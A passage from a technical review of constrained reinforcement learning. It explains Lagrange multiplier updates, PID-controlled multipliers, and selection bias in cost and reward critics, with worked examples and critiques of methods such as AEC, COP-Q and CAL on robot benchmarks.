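One remedy is to change the multiplier slowly, as the convergence proofs require, which also gives the error from changed behaviour time to fade. Tessler and colleagues require the step sizes for the policy and for λ each to add up to infinity over training, so that neither stops before it converges. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, so that noise dies out, and the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's must go to zero. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods for finding the states from which an agent can stay safe, describes the same ordering of speeds for separate reward and cost critics.

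For example, the step sizes at update k could be 1/k^0.6 for the critics, 1/k^0.8 for the policy and 1/k for λ. After a million updates they are about 0.00025, 0.000016 and 0.000001. By then the updates can hardly correct λ. The whole second million would move it by only 0.69 for each unit of excess cost.

Tessler and colleagues follow the theory only loosely in their robot experiments. The actor's learning rate is 0.0003, twice the critic's, whereas the proof requires the critic's rate to be higher (although rates for different networks aren't directly comparable). They also shrink λ's learning rate "to avoid oscillations", but only by multiplying it by 1 − 10⁻⁹ each time. Even if they did this at each of the million samples, the rate would end at 99.9% of its starting value.

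A simple model shows why slow updates also prolong overspending. Let x be the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the pursuit of reward pushes x up at a rate of 1 and the penalty pushes it down at a rate of λ, while λ follows the usual rule:

dx/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = ηx.

Starting from x = 0 and λ = 0, the solution is

x = sin(√η·t)/√η and λ = 1 − cos(√η·t).

Neither run ever settles. With η = 0.01, the cost exceeds the budget by up to 10 and a full cycle takes 63 units of time. With η = 0.0001, the excess reaches 100 and a cycle takes 628. λ swings between 0 and 2 in both cases. Slower updates give the estimators ten times as long to follow that swing, but they also let the agent exceed the budget by ten times as much. Real policies usually have some damping, but Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the learning rate of λ on their four-legged robot.

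### Treating the multiplier as a controller

In the simple model, λ is highest when the excess has already fallen back to zero, so the penalty keeps pushing the cost down after the problem is over. Stooke and colleagues recognised this delay of a quarter of a cycle in their own training curves. The usual update adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and the delay is a typical sign of a badly tuned integral controller. They replaced it with a PID controller, a standard device in industry that combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. After each measurement of J_C, the algorithm computes

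- the excess, Δ = J_C − b,
- the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ),
- the increase since an earlier measurement, D = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev),

and then sets λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D). The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is essentially the ordinary update with learning rate K_I.

The proportional term reacts to the current excess. Suppose the budget is 25, both K_I and K_P are 0.1, and the measured cost falls from 45 to 20:

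| Measured cost | Excess | λ, integral term only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 35 | 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

With the proportional term, λ is higher while the agent is over budget and lower once it is under. In the simple model, this adds friction, so the excess obeys d²x/dt² = −ηx − K_P·dx/dt. With η = 0.01, a gain K_P of 0.2 or more stops the oscillation. Stooke and colleagues derive the general version for a system with many parameters. There, the proportional term adds a multiple of ∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix, where g is the excess as a function of the parameters. The added term is never negative in any direction, so it can only increase the damping.

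The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term vanishes once the cost is at the limit, and keeping the cost there usually requires a positive λ.

The derivative term acts before the agent exceeds its cost budget. If the cost rises from 5 to 15 with a budget of 25, the proportional term is −1. A derivative gain of 0.2 adds 2, so λ becomes 1 while the agent is still within budget. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement. Stooke and colleagues warn that it may be prone to instability.

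They tested the controller with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On a button task with the four-legged robot, the ordinary update made costs oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Across four tasks with three kinds of robot, adding proportional control reduced the total excess cost over training for every integral gain below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. On the hardest navigation task, proportional control also reached combinations of high return and low total excess cost that the ordinary update didn't reach at any learning rate. Each point in these comparisons is an average of only four runs, but the improvement appears over a wide range of settings, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

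The controller has mixed effects on the value estimates. When it damps the oscillation, the preferred behaviour flips less often, so the estimators have more time to adjust. But λ also responds to noise in each new measurement, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional term by giving each new measurement a weight of 5%. They measured costs and returns but not the critics' errors, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from better value estimates.

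### How well automatic updates work

Another version of the fixed-multiplier study described earlier uses four navigation tasks and tests the update rules in more detail. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained a simple robot that can turn and move forwards or backwards. They again tried a range of fixed multipliers, in runs of ten million steps, and found the one for each task at which the final cost met the limit of 25. This best multiplier rose with task difficulty, except on the hardest task, where it dropped again. Multipliers above it quickly reduced the return.

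Spoor and colleagues then let the ordinary update adjust λ, starting from 0.001. On the two easier tasks, Circle and Goal, the agent ended with about the same return and cost as with the best fixed multiplier. On Button and Push, it earned a higher return. A changing λ can therefore improve return as well as introduce error. They attribute the gain to the order of learning. The agent with an adjustable λ first pursued reward and then corrected its costs, while the agent with a fixed λ was cautious from the start. The explanation is plausible, but neither agent had fully converged on Push when training ended, so the comparison there may partly reflect which one learned faster.

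In longer runs, repeated six times, the ordinary update made λ oscillate noticeably. Spoor and colleagues compared it with a controller that had proportional and integral terms but no derivative term. The percentages below are the share of time steps with costs above the limit, counted from when the agent first met the limit.

| Task | Best return, ordinary update | Time over limit | Best return, controller | Time over limit |
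|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | never met the limit | – |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

The controller kept λ steadier on every task but got better results on only two. The percentages can mislead because they don't show how far the cost exceeds the limit, and an agent that holds its cost right at the limit will be slightly above it about half the time. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control moves the stability problem to the choice of gains without solving it.

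However, their settings make this a weak test of PID control. Both gains were 0.0001, while the ordinary update had a learning rate of 0.035. By the published formulas, an excess of 25 adds 0.875 to λ at each ordinary update, but the controller's integral term adds only 0.0025. The proportional gain was 2,500 to 10,000 times smaller than the ones Stooke and colleagues used, so it contributed almost nothing. The experiment mostly compared a fast integral update with a very slow one. The slower update alone would make λ look steadier, and it could explain the failure on Goal. If λ changes once per 20,000-step epoch and the excess stays at 25, λ needs 20 million steps to reach 2.5. More than half of the fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues tried on that task were 4 or higher. They acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains.

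Other researchers had trouble with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID controller and the ordinary update "even after significant tuning efforts". On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both had an average return of 2.91. The controller had a lower average cost, 13.72 against 16.65, but a higher cost in the worst 1% of episodes, at least 83 against 64. *LOCU* (2026) tested a set of gains on a task with several constraints and found that costs followed their limits fairly steadily only for a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001. Multiple multipliers affect each other through the policy they share, so gains that are safe for one constraint may not be safe for many.

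*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller meant to depend less on how its gains are tuned. The controller estimates the net effect of everything besides λ that changes the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to cancel it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a temporary one that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly. If an untrained agent has a steady cost of 125 and the real limit is 25, the temporary limit starts at 125, so λ doesn't rise sharply at first. On standard benchmarks, the largest reductions were 74% in the rate of violations and 67% in average cost.

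Once the temporary limit has reached the real one, Zhang and colleagues' formula for λ is an ordinary PID controller whose gains are set by three other parameters, so its lasting benefit must come from better gains. They derive a safe lower bound for the gains, but a designer would have to estimate the two quantities it depends on, which are how strongly the disturbances can react to the cost and how fast they can change.

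*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds λ without a running total. It holds a batch of trips fixed, combines it with the current policy's cost, and solves a small problem in which λ is the only unknown. A regularisation term in the problem favours some values of λ over others. If that term is weak, λ could change a lot from one batch to the next.

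## Why are learned costs too low or too high, and how is that corrected?

Learned values can be consistently too high or too low even with a fixed multiplier and a shared next action. The agent chooses actions by comparing imperfect estimates, so it tends to choose actions whose errors make them look better than they are. This selection bias pushes reward values up and cost values down. Unlike the own-best rule's overestimation, which occurs even when every value is exact, selection bias comes from noise and can affect any algorithm that improves its policy with its own estimates.

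Suppose the car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Both actions have the same reward value and a true crash risk of 0.04. The reward estimates are exact, but each cost estimate is either 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, with equal probability. Because the rewards are tied, the car picks the action with the lower estimated cost. That estimate is 0.05 if both are too high and 0.03 in the other three of the four equally likely cases, so it averages (0.05 + 3 × 0.03)/4 = 0.035. This is 0.005 below the true risk, even though each action's estimate is right on average.

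The bias grows with the number of actions. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for rewards when M actions have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ. The Q-learning target is then too high by γτ(M − 1)/(M + 1) on average, which is a third of γτ for two actions and more than three quarters of it for eight. If an agent always picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, the cost target is too low by the same amount.

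Bootstrapping adds these errors up. If every later state involved such a choice and each one added an error δ, the total error B would satisfy B = γ(B + δ), which gives B = 99δ at γ = 0.99. Real errors should be smaller, because in many states one action is clearly better and a little noise doesn't change the choice.

Actor–critic agents have the same problem, even though they don't compare a list of actions. The actor is updated in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, and some of those increases are errors. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that this causes overestimation for actors that output a single action, under mild assumptions. They also compared DDPG's value estimates with its actual returns on two simulated walking robots and found clear overestimation.

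### Why the bias depends on the multiplier

When the multiplier λ is 0, the car ignores its cost estimates, so errors in them can't affect its choice. As λ grows, its choice moves toward the action with the lowest estimated cost.

A small model shows the change in between. Take two equally good actions whose reward and cost errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_R and σ_C. The error in the combined score then has standard deviation s = √(σ_R² + λ²σ_C²), and the higher of the two scores is too high by s/√π on average. Cost errors supply a fraction λ²σ_C²/s² of the variance and the same fraction of this excess. Dividing that part by λ turns it back into units of cost:

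average cost error of the chosen action = −λσ_C² / (s√π).

The average reward error is σ_R²/(s√π). With σ_R = 1 and σ_C = 0.01, the errors are:

| λ | Reward value too high by | Cost value too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.0056 |

As λ rises, the bias moves from the reward estimator to the cost estimator, so a correction that works at one stage of training may be wrong at another.

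### Two networks: take the lower or the higher?

One remedy is to choose an action with one network and evaluate it with another. If their errors are independent, the second network won't tend to repeat the first one's error on the chosen action. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this helped little when the second network was the target network, because the two networks were too similar. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated values, because they learned from the same replay buffer and from each other's targets.

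Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed clipped double Q-learning, which trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. This can make values too low, but they consider that much less harmful than making them too high. The policy avoids actions that look bad, so the values of those actions are less likely to spread to other states. Their algorithm TD3 uses this rule, and so does SAC.

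A designer who copies the rule to costs gets the opposite of caution. The lower of two cost estimates is too low even before the agent chooses an action, and the choice lowers it further. The mirror image of the reward rule is to take the higher cost estimate. In the obstacle example, with two networks whose errors are independent, the average error in the chosen action's cost would be:

| Cost estimate used | λ = 0 (costs ignored) | Very large λ (lowest cost chosen) |
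|---|---|---|
| One network | 0 | −0.005 |
| Lower of two | −0.005 | −0.00875 |
| Average of two | 0 | −0.00375 |
| Higher of two | +0.005 | +0.00125 |

Taking the higher estimate almost removes the error at a very large λ but makes cost estimates too high at λ = 0, and no row in the table is accurate at both values.

Overestimated costs also last longer in one respect, because a car that overestimates the risk of a manoeuvre avoids it and collects no data that could correct the mistake, whereas a car that underestimates the risk tries the manoeuvre, crashes and learns from the crashes. Lan and colleagues demonstrated the equivalent problem with underestimated rewards in a small task where one action ended the episode with a reward of 0 and the other led to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards averaged +0.1, ordinary Q-learning learned fastest, and Double Q-learning,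 which tends to underestimate, settled on a suboptimal policy. When they averaged −0.1, Double Q-learning learned fastest.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost values estimated by two existing algorithms, one of them the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues, with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low. Selection bias may not be the only cause. Both algorithms are on-policy, and a cost network whose estimates start near zero will underestimate costs until it has learned how high they are.

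Gao and colleagues then used the higher of two cost networks' estimates on two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimate without removing it, which they attribute to correlated errors in the two networks. Their own method, MICE, stores states where the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts this extra cost by comparing estimates with sampled returns. The estimates ended up closer to the true costs, and the agents broke the limit less often. Adding a fixed constant instead worked worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

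Using more cost networks allows finer control over caution. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the average of several cost estimates plus k standard deviations. If the average is 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.01 and k is 2, the agent assumes a cost of 0.06 and, with a budget of 0.05, rejects behaviour that may be acceptable. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of upper estimate for learning from a fixed dataset and acknowledges that this narrows the agent's choice of policies.

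Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use critics that predict a range of possible total costs. Their algorithm, COX-Q, pools the predictions of all its cost critics and discards the lowest few. Discarding too many can hold back learning on navigation tasks with rare costs and rewards, so for those tasks they kept all the predictions and used a cautious estimate only when updating the policy and multiplier. The error of COX-Q's cost values approached zero during training, while the other off-policy algorithms were too cautious or unstable. But early in training, COX-Q also underestimated costs and exceeded the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan conclude that this estimation error, more than how the agent explores, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

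### A measured change of sign

In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how the multiplier affects the error. They trained SAC on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, for 200,000 steps at four fixed multipliers. With each multiplier, they tried the lower, the average and the higher of two cost estimates.

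Costs were overestimated by up to about 300 at λ = 0 and underestimated by up to about 600 at λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. These errors are very large compared with the cost limits for five other speed-limited robots in the same paper, which range from 20 to 152. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single one of the three estimates works throughout a training run in which λ changes.

The model with independent errors predicts no selection bias in cost at λ = 0, so it doesn't explain the overestimate. Correlated errors could. A hopping robot earns reward for moving forward and pays for moving fast, so a network that overestimates its future speed would get both values too high. An agent that picks the highest reward estimate would then also tend to pick an overestimated cost. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average cost error in the two-action model becomes

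(ρσ_Rσ_C − λσ_C²) / (s√π), where s is again the standard deviation of the error in the combined score.

For a positive ρ, this is positive at λ = 0 and changes sign at λ = ρσ_R/σ_C. On Hopper the sign changed at a λ below 0.1, which would require a weak correlation or cost errors much larger than the reward errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the correlation, and ordinary training error may account for part of the overestimate.

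### Adaptive Ensemble C-learning

Zhang and colleagues respond by adjusting the amount of caution during training. Their method, Adaptive Ensemble C-learning (AEC), trains N cost networks and controls them with a whole number K between −(N − 1) and N − 1. The estimate C^{N,K} is

- the average of the highest N − K estimates if K is positive,
- the average of the lowest N − |K| estimates if K is negative,
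- the average of all N if K is 0.

Suppose five networks estimate an action's cost as 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.11. The combined estimate is 0.02 at K = −4, 0.03 at K = −2, 0.05 at K = 0, about 0.067 at K = 2 and 0.11 at K = 4. The cost target is c + γC^{N,K}(s′, a′), with a′ sampled from the policy.

The supporting theorem adapts the one by Lan and colleagues. It assumes that M actions have identical true reward values and identical true cost values, and that each network's cost error is evenly spread between −τ and τ. The average error then rises with K. At the lowest K, it is at most γτ(1 − 2t), where

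t = M(M − 1)···1 / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N)···(1 + 1/N)].

With enough networks t approaches 1, so this bound becomes negative and the lowest K guarantees an underestimate.

For the highest K, the paper gives a lower bound of γτ(1 + 2t). This can't be right because it exceeds γτ, the largest error the assumptions allow. The correct bound follows by symmetry. The estimate for any action the agent picks is at least the lowest of the M actions' estimates, and the average error of that lowest estimate is γτ(2t − 1). This is also positive when N is large enough, so the paper's conclusion still holds: some settings of K underestimate the cost, others overestimate it, and the algorithm can search between them.

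The number of networks, N, needed to make the corrected bound positive depends on the number of actions, M. Two networks are enough for two actions. Eight actions need more than two networks, and ten are enough. The robots in the experiments have continuous actions, and for any fixed N, t falls to 0 as M grows without limit. Similar actions have similar errors, which makes the effective number of actions smaller, but the theorem doesn't give that number. It also assumes that the networks' errors are independent, although the networks learn from the same data.

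To set K, the algorithm runs the current policy on a test trajectory. For every state and action along it, the algorithm computes the discounted cost that followed and subtracts it from the networks' estimates. The average difference, δ, is positive if the networks overestimate. A PID controller converts δ, its running total and its rate of change into a new K, rounded to a whole number. (As printed, the formula raises K when δ is positive, which would make an overestimate worse. Its gains must be negative, or δ must have the opposite sign.)

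These test runs are least reliable for rare costs. If 4% of trips end in a crash, most test trips contain no crash, so the networks appear to overestimate the cost even when their estimates are exactly right. Measuring the crash rate with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 400 trips. The problem is smaller for steady costs. A trajectory that stops after 1,000 steps omits later costs, so at γ = 0.99 the computed values would be about 10% too low on average unless the algorithm corrects for the omission.

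Zhang and colleagues added AEC to SAC and to a variant called TQC, whose critics predict a distribution of returns. They compared the resulting algorithms, AECSAC and AECTQC, with five on-policy algorithms over five runs each. The table gives average reward and, after the slash, average cost. The "Best on-policy" column shows the on-policy algorithm with the highest reward on each task. In every case, that algorithm stayed within the cost limit.

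| Task (cost limit) | Best on-policy | AECSAC | AECTQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103.12) | 1,469 / 101.4 | 1,646 / 93.0 | 1,765 / 103.2 |
| HalfCheetah (151.99) | 1,486 / 151.8 | 1,561 / 150.8 | 1,464 / 141.0 |
| Humanoid (20.14) | 4,578 / 19.4 | 5,102 / 18.7 | 4,959 / 20.2 |
| Swimmer (24.52) | 36.7 / 23.5 | 45.8 / 18.1 | 51.8 / 24.1 |
| Walker2d (81.89) | 2,186 / 79.5 | 2,954 / 77.9 | 2,826 / 80.3 |
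| Ant, circling (50) | 763 / 46.0 | 3,636 / 48.3 | 4,022 / 49.7 |
| Humanoid, circling (50) | 593 / 47.5 | 1,936 / 48.5 | 1,692 / 50.1 |
| Point robot to goal (3) | 5.8 / 2.8 | 22.2 / 2.9 | 8.1 / 3.4 |
| Car robot to goal (3) | 3.5 / 2.4 | 7.4 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 0.4 |

AECSAC got more reward than every on-policy algorithm on all nine tasks and stayed within every cost limit. AECTQC slightly exceeded the limit on four tasks. But off-policy algorithms usually learn more from the same amount of data, so much of the advantage may come from SAC and TQC themselves. In a separate change, the new algorithms also estimate the policy's cost from the first states of episodes when they update λ.

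A more informative test of AEC is an ablation on Walker2d and Swimmer, where learning curves fluctuated more when the algorithms used the plain average of the same number of cost networks. Changing N from 10 to 15 or 20 made little difference to AECSAC. The ablation supports using a nonzero K, but a fixed positive K might have worked as well, and Zhang and colleagues don't report testing one.

### When reward and cost errors go together

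AEC corrects the cost estimate separately from the reward estimate, which ignores useful information if their errors are correlated. Suppose the networks that predict a high cost for overtaking also tend to predict a high reward, perhaps because they predict a higher speed for the car. An agent that assumes the high cost and the low reward is then planning for a combination that none of its networks predicts.

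*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlation to avoid this excess caution. It trains three networks, each with one output for reward and one for cost. For each next action, it computes the means μ_R and μ_C of the three pairs, their standard deviations σ_R and σ_C, and their correlation ρ. The general method subtracts βLu from the vector of means, where β sets the amount of caution and u contains the weights on cost and reward, scaled to length 1. L is the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix, a triangular matrix for which LLᵀ equals the covariance matrix.

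For one cost and one reward, with weights −λ and 1, this works out as

cautious cost = μ_C + βσ_C · λ/√(1 + λ²),

cautious reward = μ_R − βσ_R · (√(1 − ρ²) − ρλ)/√(1 + λ²).

Cost comes first in the ordering, so its estimate depends only on its own uncertainty. The reward estimate then accounts for what the higher cost implies about reward. For example, if μ_R = 10, σ_R = 2, μ_C = 5, σ_C = 1 and λ = β = 1, the cautious cost is 5.71 regardless of the correlation between reward and cost. With no correlation, the cautious reward is 8.59 and the combined score is 2.88. With a correlation of 0.6, the cautious reward rises to 9.72 and the score to 4.01. COP-Q uses these estimates both in its training targets and when it improves the policy.

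The cost correction also grows with λ, as selection bias does. If σ_R = σ_C, it depends on λ in exactly the same way as the bias in the independent two-action model, and β = 1/√π, or about 0.56, would cancel that bias. This match fails when reward and cost have very different scales. With σ_R = 1 and σ_C = 0.01, the correction is almost at full strength by λ = 10, where the table above shows hardly any cost bias. A designer would need to bring reward and cost to similar scales first. A large λ can also push the "cautious" reward above its mean. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, it would be 11.0 at λ = 10, which could bring back the overestimation of reward that the method is meant to prevent.

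Li, Zanger and colleagues first tested COP-Q on robots whose episodes end when they fall. The weights on the two signals both stay at 1, so this is not a constrained problem with a changing multiplier. They compared COP-Q with three baselines. One had a separate pair of critics for each signal, one took the lower estimate of each signal from shared critics, and one used the critic with the lower total. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes.

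| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Lower estimate of each signal | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Lower total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

The striking humanoid result comes from a comparison with baselines that fell in more than 90% of episodes, so they had barely learned the task. The "safety" signal also included forward speed, which left only energy use in the reward signal. When the safety signal recorded only whether the robot was upright, COP-Q lost its safety advantage over separate pairs and trained erratically on Hopper and the humanoid. This happens because the networks' safety estimates then differ little, so small errors in the estimated covariance can change L a lot. A cost that is 1 for a rare crash and 0 otherwise could create the same problem.

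On constrained tasks, COP-Q kept costs below or close to the limit. On tasks with speed limits, SAC with a multiplier and a single cost critic exceeded the limit on three of four robots. Versions with cautious cost estimates were safer but learned more slowly. On four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, two such versions ended with almost no cost and much less return than COP-Q. On three of those four tasks, COP-Q roughly matched ORAC, a more elaborate algorithm that also explores actively.

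COP-Q's advantage was largest on the speed-limited humanoid, where the average correlation between reward and safety was −0.39. The correlation was close to zero for Ant and Walker2d. Safety presumably means the negative of cost here, since a positive correlation between reward and cost is what makes the reward estimate less cautious in the formula. On the navigation tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.25, which at λ = 1 would reduce the caution about reward by about 9% to 28%. The effect is stronger at larger λ, but other differences between the algorithms may also explain part of the gap in return.

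### Changing how the actor learns

Another approach is to make the actor search less hard for high estimates. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, 2023) starts with agents that estimate a single value for rewards and fixed penalties combined. SAC and TD3 counter overestimation by using the lower of two networks' estimates, but this isn't guaranteed to cancel the error exactly. Because rewards and penalties are summed, the remaining error can also make the agent overemphasise one of them.

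Markowitz and colleagues trained agents on 24 combinations of robot, obstacles, task and penalty size, with five runs each. SAC and TD3 underestimated the combined value on every task with the two simpler robots. They usually earned high rewards only when costs were almost ignored. The researchers argue that off-policy agents rely too heavily on early experience, so an agent that first learns to avoid obstacles may never learn to reach the goal.

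One tested remedy was to reset all the policy and value networks every 200,000 steps while keeping the replay buffer. The new networks learn from the whole buffer, so the first part of training influences them less. Resets reduced the value errors and often helped SAC and TD3 recover from poor performance. But performance can drop after each reset, a serious drawback if the robot incurs real costs while it learns.

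The OPAC² algorithm changes the policy update. The actors in SAC and TD3 follow the slope of the critic's estimate towards actions with higher estimated values, including overestimated ones. OPAC² samples actions from its policy and makes those with a positive advantage more likely. An overestimated action still gains probability, but the actor doesn't follow the slope towards it. OPAC² needs only one Q network, plus a network for the average value of each state.

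The constrained version has both kinds of network for reward and for cost, and combines their advantages as A_R − λA_C. It updates λ from recently observed costs, so errors in the cost network don't directly affect that update. On navigation tasks, all the constrained agents reached the cost target, which was half the cost of an unconstrained agent. OPAC² earned the most reward on every task, even when SAC and TD3 used resets. Giving SAC and TD3 a second cost network always improved their reward at least slightly, with similar costs.

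On ten control tasks without competing penalties, OPAC² did worse than SAC overall and about as well as TD3, though it more reliably learned at least something. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that its policy updates are noisier.

### What each correction requires

| Method | Extra networks | Extra data or tuning | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of two cost estimates | One cost network | None | Too cautious when λ is small; less effective if the networks make the same errors |
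| Average plus k standard deviations | Several cost networks | k | May exclude good policies that meet the budget |
| AEC | 10 to 20 cost networks in the tests | Test trajectories and three gains | Rare costs make the measured error unreliable |
| COP-Q | Three networks with two outputs each | β | Unstable if the networks' estimates hardly differ or are almost perfectly correlated |
| Periodic resets | None | Time between resets | Repeated drops in performance during training |
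| OPAC² | A state-value network for each signal, but no second Q network | A different policy update | May learn less well without competing signals |

AEC's test trajectories are probably more of a burden than its extra networks. Simulated trajectories are easy to generate, but on a real car, every test trip takes time and could end in a crash. COP-Q and OPAC² correct their values without separate test trips, but they don't measure whether the values are right. A designer using either could still compare predicted and observed costs on the trips the agent makes anyway, allowing for its exploratory actions.

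None of these papers compares AEC, COP-Q and OPAC² with one another. Each reports gains over some version of SAC with a multiplier, but the robots, cost limits and amounts of training differ, so the published results can't be used to rank the three.

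## What happens when the cost estimate also sets the multiplier?

A constrained agent uses its cost estimator to rank actions by the combined score Q_R − λQ_C. Many off-policy algorithms also use the estimator, instead of measured costs, to get the policy's expected cost J_C for the multiplier update λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − b)).

Ranking actions and updating the multiplier require different kinds of accuracy. An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels when the actions are ranked. Suppose two actions have equal rewards and true costs of 7 and 8, but the estimator gives 4 and 5. The first action still scores better, by the correct margin. The error doesn't cancel in the multiplier update, because the algorithm compares the estimate with a fixed budget. With a budget of 5, a true cost of 7 should raise λ by 2η. An estimate of 4 lowers it by η instead, so λ falls while the agent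 is breaking the constraint.

If η = 0.1 and λ starts at 2, λ will reach zero in 20 updates unless the estimate changes. As λ falls, the agent gives cost less weight and its true cost rises. The multiplier stops falling only when the estimate reaches the budget of 5. If the estimate is still 3 too low, the true cost is then 8, which is 60% over budget, even though the estimate is exactly on budget. An estimate that is always 3 too high would leave the true cost at 2, which is safe but probably gives up reward.

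In the two-action model, selection bias makes the estimated costs of chosen actions too low, and this bias grows with the multiplier λ. Costs are therefore most likely to be underestimated on tasks that need a high multiplier.

### A cautious estimate and a steadier multiplier

Wu and colleagues designed an off-policy algorithm around this difference. They point out that, for a given cost estimate, the best λ is infinite if the estimate is above the budget and zero if it is below. Near the budget, a tiny error can therefore move λ in the wrong direction. A reward estimate isn't compared with a threshold, so it can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly.

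The first experiments used SAC with an ordinary multiplier on the one-legged Hopper and on a navigation task with buttons and moving obstacles. Averaging the discounted costs over 100 episodes of the current policy gave the true cost. The cost estimates were much too low, and the agents did poorly at meeting their limits.

The first part of the remedy, conservative policy optimisation, is the method described earlier, which adds k standard deviations to the average estimate of several cost networks. The networks share the same structure and training data and differ only in their initial weights. The policy and multiplier updates both use this cautious estimate. Each cost network's bootstrap target instead uses only that network's own target copy, so the added caution doesn't build up from one state to the next.

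Suppose the networks' average is 4, the true cost is 7 and the budget is 5. With k = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, the cautious estimate is 5.5, so λ rises. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 4.5, so λ falls even though the true cost is over budget. The method depends on the networks' estimates differing when they are wrong, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. On the button task, the cautious estimate was not above the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how rarely costs occur there.

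The second part, local policy convexification, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the budget. Write Ĉ for the average cautious estimate and κ for the strength of the penalty. The policy then maximises

average Q_R − λ(Ĉ − b) − (κ/2)(Ĉ − b)²,

unless Ĉ is more than λ/κ below the budget, in which case it maximises reward alone. In the policy's gradient, this amounts to replacing λ with

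λ̃ = max(0, λ + κ(Ĉ − b)).

For example, take λ = 2, κ = 10 and a budget of 5. If Ĉ is 5.3, the effective multiplier is 5. If Ĉ is 4.9, it is 1, and at 4.8 or below it is zero. The penalty therefore responds to Ĉ immediately, before λ changes. The adjustment to λ has the same form as the proportional term in PID control, with κ as the gain, except that the excess cost comes from learned estimates instead of measured costs.

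Wu and colleagues prove that if κ is large enough, a combined measure of how fast the policy and λ change keeps falling as they approach a local optimum. The proof assumes continuous, exact updates. They also argue that a steadier policy collects more data about the same behaviour, so the cost networks' estimates move closer together, the extra caution shrinks and the agent can use more of its budget. The theorem doesn't cover this step, but on both example tasks the disagreement between the networks shrank towards zero while the cautious estimate approached the measured cost.

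The complete algorithm, CAL, was tested on five navigation tasks and four speed-limited robots, with six runs each. It clearly outperformed three off-policy algorithms, including SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier, in training runs of 100,000 to 500,000 steps. CAL roughly matched the reward of the best on-policy algorithms, which trained for 5 million steps, although one of them earned more reward on several navigation tasks. None of the on-policy algorithms met the cost limit on every task.

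CAL usually made 20 network updates per environment step, more than most of the other off-policy algorithms made by default, which could explain some of its lead. Wu and colleagues tested this on two tasks by giving the other algorithms up to 20 updates per step as well. Those algorithms then earned higher rewards but did not stay within the cost limits any better.

The ablations show that both parts matter. With k = 0, violations rose sharply, and on two of the three tasks the final policy was still over the limit. With κ = 0, performance oscillated severely. CAL with k = 0.5 had fewer violations during training than the cautious estimate alone with k = 2, so steadier updates reduced violations more than a large extra margin did. A very large κ slowed learning, and the published values range from 10 to 1,000 depending on the robot.

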